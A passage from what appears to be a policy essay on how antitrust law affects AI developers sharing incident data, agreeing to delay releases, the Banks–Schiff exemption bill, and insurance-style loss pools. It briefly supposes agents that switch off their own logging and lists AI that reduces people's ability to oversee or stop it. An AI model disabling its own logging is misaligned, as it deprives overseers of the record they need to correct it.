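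Until 2023, the federal agencies offered a rule of thumb, first written for health care. They would not normally challenge an exchange of price or cost data if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed. No company could supply more than 25% of any figure, and it had to be impossible to tell which company had supplied which data. The leading AI developers might have failed this test even before the agencies withdrew it. If three companies share 84% of the market, at least one has 28% or more, and its share of the pooled records could also exceed the 25% limit.

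The agencies also had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Those guidelines treated most collaborations as safe from antitrust challenge if the participants' combined market share was 20% or less, which would not have helped the leading developers either.

An exchange that failed such a test was not necessarily illegal, but companies had to rely on their lawyers' judgement. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private companies can all sue. A private claimant that wins can usually collect three times its losses.

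### Sharing an incident description

A developer might tell its competitors in a short notice that a refund agent read "48.0" as 480, that an approval limit stopped the payment, and that comparing the refund with the order would have caught the mistake sooner. The legal risk depends on what else the developer includes in the notice.

| Detail in the notice | Value for safety | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
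| The mistake and how to catch it | High | Very low |
| The type of model involved | Some, because others can check similar models | Low |
| The retailer's name | None | Tells competitors who the customer is |
| The release date of the repaired agent | Little | Reveals product plans |
| The price of the repaired agent | None | High, because it could help competitors coordinate prices |

Most of the useful details carry little antitrust risk. A court would probably accept the notice under the rule of reason, since it could prevent accidents and contains nothing about how the companies compete. Felstead likewise thinks that sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious concerns. De-identification protects the retailer's privacy and removes much of the antitrust risk.

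The notice could still become evidence of an illegal agreement if its recipients then decided together how to respond. Each can add the check to its own agent, but an agreement among them to stop selling refund agents until the summer would be much harder to defend.

### Agreeing to delay a release

Suppose two developers are about to release new agents and both discover that their agents sometimes switch off their own logging. Three months' work would fix the problem and save each developer an expected $20 million in accident costs. A developer that delays alone would lose $50 million in sales to its rival, but if both delay, each would lose only $5 million.

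A developer that delays alone is therefore $30 million worse off, but if both delay, each is $15 million better off. Both release the faulty agents unless they agree to delay, in which case customers wait three months for safer products.

But companies with no safety problem could profit from the same agreement. A developer whose agent was not ready might welcome a reason to keep its rival's off the market. Courts ordinarily treat agreements to restrict output as illegal per se. Even under the rule of reason, the developers could not simply argue that safety mattered more than competition. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' society defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court refused to weigh that danger against the loss of competition.

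The form of the arrangement makes a large difference under antitrust law. Felstead examined four versions of a scheme, proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work after a model fails a safety test.

| Version | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause | Considerable risk of being illegal per se |
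| Each developer signs with the same auditor, and all pause if one model fails | Still risky, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
| A law requires the pause | No violation |

A developer can therefore legally publish the logging fault, delay its own agent and leave its rival to make its own decision, but doing so does not address the $50 million.

### Felstead's proposals and the Banks–Schiff bill

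Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that companies may avoid even lawful cooperation because they fear an investigation, and proposes several ways to reassure them. Congress could widen a law that protects registered research ventures from per se treatment and triple damages. It could also create an antitrust exemption like the one for sharing cybersecurity warnings. The antitrust agencies could issue new guidelines, and Felstead notes that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing the old ones. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan.

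The best reply to Felstead comes from Lehane, who said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies may sometimes use fear of antitrust law as an excuse not to cooperate, as some self-driving companies seemed to do with privacy.

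But antitrust concerns do appear to affect what companies discuss. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that these concerns had kept members from talking about how to counter distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. Countering distillation could involve jointly restricting who may use a model, so lawyers have good reason to be nervous about it. Meserole's testimony is weaker evidence that lawyers would block a notice about a misread refund.

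Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in July 2026. The bill follows the cybersecurity approach and would exempt two activities from antitrust law, with different conditions for each.

| | Exchanging information or assistance | Delaying or limiting a model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only to address a listed security risk | The same |
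| Notice to the Justice Department | Not needed | Needed before the delay starts |
| Approval by the Justice Department | Not needed | Not needed |
| Explicit exclusion of price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts and exchanges of prices or costs | Yes | No, though the purpose test should exclude most of these |
| What the public learns | Whatever the companies choose to publish | The notice stays secret |

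A company relying on the exemption would have to prove its good faith and its purpose. A company receiving information would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the arrangement would probably increase the risks overall.

The list of risks includes theft of models by hostile states, help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee or stop it. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify, but the refund notice would not, so developers that shared the notice would still depend on the rule of reason. The exemption would therefore leave out most of the everyday failures that a small company needs to hear about.

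Small developers could use the exemption too, as Just Security emphasises. But permission to share does not get them into anyone's club. The bill does not require companies to admit competitors or publish lessons, and a competitor harmed by a secret delay might not know that it had happened. (Just Security's article is an advocate's account, since its writers had developed an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors.)

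The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to *S. 5105 (119th)* (PolicySoup, 2026). In September, Claims Journal cited an unnamed source in reporting that the sponsors' proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of that bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). An exemption would become law only if it remained in the final text passed by both chambers and signed by the president.

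### Whether an exemption would protect the leaders

Ferguson said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He was giving a personal opinion, as Godoy reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies requested a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond sharing incident reports.

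*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. OpenAI's own position gives this suspicion some support, because if honest safety work is already legal, an exemption might mainly benefit companies that cooperate dishonestly. The market leaders could also use a slowdown to protect their position, since a delay least harms companies that already have customers.

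Defenders of a clear rule can reply that a company may spend years and millions of dollars on an antitrust case even if it wins, so the rule would encourage lawful cooperation that would otherwise not happen. This argument is stronger for exchanges of information, which seldom reduce competition, than for joint delays, which the law treats strictly because they harm customers.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) similarly opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked them in November about agreements to slow or coordinate new capabilities. One noted that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and warned that agencies should not start trading off competition against other social goals. The Chamber did not name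 the experts or say how many took part, so their answers are more useful as arguments than as a survey.

Guidance would be quicker to write and easier to correct than a statute, but it would not bind private claimants or the states. In 2014, the agencies announced that antitrust law should not obstruct the sharing of cybersecurity information, but companies remained uncertain enough that Congress passed an exemption 20 months later.

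Safety rules can protect large companies from competition even without an antitrust exemption. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) criticises Anthropic's proposal for outside evaluation of the most powerful models, under which courts could block some releases. Anthropic already pays for the safety staff, lawyers and evaluators that the rules would require, so the rules would add more to a challenger's costs. Provos notes that the open model GLM 5.2 costs $1.40 per million input tokens, against $10 for Anthropic's Fable 5. A costly approval process could keep such cheap competitors out of the market.

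Anthropic's proposal would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, so most start-ups would be exempt. Provos answers that a challenger would fall under the rules just as it became a serious competitor. Provos, who develops an open-source system for running agents, also has an interest in open models.

The argument is about licensing releases, not data, but licensing rules and limited access to data could reinforce each other. Suppose a regulator required every monitor to pass a test on real failures, and only the Forum's members had real failures to practise on. The members would then control part of what a newcomer needed to enter the market. Giving newcomers the same practice cases would make the rule much less of a barrier.

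### How insurers pool their losses

Insurance companies have shared information about accidents for generations. In 1944, the Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law applied to them. Congress responded the next year with the McCarran–Ferguson Act, which exempts the business of insurance where states regulate it, except for boycotts, coercion and intimidation.

Insurers send records of their policies and claims to an organisation such as the Insurance Services Office. It combines the records and estimates how much an average policy will cost in claims. Each insurer then adds its own expenses and profit to set a price.

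A small insurer needs this help because it has too few records of its own. Suppose it sells 2,000 policies, one in 100 leads to a claim each year, and the average claim costs $10,000. The insurer should expect 20 claims a year, so the true cost is $100 per policy. But if claims are independent, the number will typically vary by about √20, or 4.5, so an estimate from one year's claims could easily be $78 or $122.

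| | Expected claims | Typical error | Error per $100 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small insurer | 20 | 22% | $22 |
| Pool of 100 small insurers | 2,000 | 2.2% | $2.20 |

An insurer that guesses $78 will attract customers and lose money on them, while one that guesses $122 will struggle to sell policies. A large insurer with 200,000 policies can make the better estimate alone. The pool gives small insurers the same accuracy without telling them what the large one charges. (The calculation ignores differences in the size of claims, which make small samples even less reliable.)

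Critics argue that the exemption protects much more than pooling old records. The organisations that combine the data also project future losses, which gives competitors a common starting point for their prices. Until around 1990, the Insurance Services Office published recommended prices that included expenses and profit. Nineteen states accused insurers of using the organisation to help remove some kinds of cover from the market, and the case reached the Supreme Court in 1993. The Court let part of it continue because some of the alleged conduct could count as a boycott.

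A commission that reviewed antitrust law for Congress was also sceptical of the exemption. It reported in 2007 that the rule of reason could already protect beneficial data sharing, much as the Chamber's experts think it can for AI. A January 2021 law ended most of the exemption for health insurers but kept protection for collecting and distributing historical loss data. This is a useful model for AI because it protects data pooling without protecting price agreements.

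### A pool for AI insurers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents from public reports and their customers' private records. It also proposes a common format for incidents and independent research into failures that could affect many companies at once. Governments would require disclosure of severe incidents and run a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modelled on aviation's.

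They expect any one insurer's data advantage to shrink quickly. The length of task that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, so old insurance claims soon describe agents that nobody uses. This is a good reason to doubt the value of a large archive, but a weaker reason to expect small companies to catch up, because a company with many customers keeps receiving new records as its old ones lose value. The pool's records would become outdated just as quickly, so the pool would have to distribute lessons within weeks to be of much use.

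AI claims are also less independent than the example above assumes. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. One fault could cause claims at 100 insurers in the same week, and a pool of those claims would count the same event many times. To estimate such risks, the proposal calls for modeling possible catastrophes, including the failure of a supplier that many companies depend on.

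Insurers could still collect incident data well. One insurer may cover customers of several developers, so it can notice that a failure is common when no single developer would. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could require a technical investigation before settling a major claim. This would help with the cost of finding causes, which discourages companies from investigating when competitors will share the result. But insurers hear mainly about losses, so they would miss near misses such as the £480 refund that a clerk stopped, which would never lead to a claim.

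Trout and colleagues cite as one precedent the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled malpractice claims to improve medical practice. They credit it with helping to sharply reduce deaths and with making insurance easier to obtain. Doctors could follow its advice whether or not their insurer had contributed.

The proposal's backers have a commercial interest in it. The lead author and three others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and several more come from insurers and brokers such as QBE, Generali and Aon. These companies could sell more cover if they had better data. Contributors also include people at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose customers might buy more agents if they could insure them. However, the paper states that a contributor need not endorse every claim in it.

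### What the cybersecurity exemption achieved

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of an attack, defensive measures and related help without breaking antitrust law. This exemption covers ordinary cyberattacks, including some carried out by AI agents, but not errors such as a refund agent misreading a number.

The law lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it temporarily. In June 2026, ArcaMax reported that a long-term renewal was still stalled, partly because of political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency. A draft AI bill from that month would extend the law through the 2035 fiscal year. Companies are unlikely to set up a lasting pool of AI safety data if their legal protection could expire before the next budget deal.

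Legal protection also did not guarantee a steady supply of information. In 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of warnings shared through the government's automated system under the Act had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and the number of participants by more than half. One reason was that an important federal agency had stopped contributing. The figures cover only the government's system, and companies may have shared more through private groups. Still, a pool that depends on one large contributor can shrink sharply when that contributor leaves, which would be a danger for an AI pool that relied on three or four developers.

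### Conditions for a pool that helps newcomers

A pool would need four features to help newcomers without making collusion easier. The Forum and the Banks–Schiff bill each supply only some of them.

| Condition | The Forum's exchange | The Banks–Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|
| Open membership | Six large companies, with plans to add other leading developers | Small companies may share, but no pool has to admit them |
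| Published lessons | Some general resources; no routine publication of shared incidents | No duty to publish |
| Neutral host | An industry body | None required |
| No exchange of prices or product plans | Information restricted to safety uses | Excludes price and cost information but does not mention product plans |

A pool with open membership could still require good security and a promise to use the records only for safety, as long as small companies could meet the same terms. It should not require each member to contribute a minimum number of incidents, because that would exclude newcomers that have seen few and might reward companies for carelessness that causes more. A fee based on sales would be easier for a small company to pay than an equal share of the costs.

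The host should be able to remove customers' names, release dates and prices before any competitor sees a record. It also needs to be independent enough to publish a warning that embarrasses a large member. An industry body could do this if outsiders held enough board seats, but a host that depends on a few members for money and records will find it hard to offend them.

Opening the pool could make its members less candid. The Forum observes that sharing depends on trust and that companies withhold information if they fear losing a competitive advantage. A host could reassure members by publishing only short warnings, which companies outside the pool could also read, and giving the detailed test cases only to approved members, including small companies.
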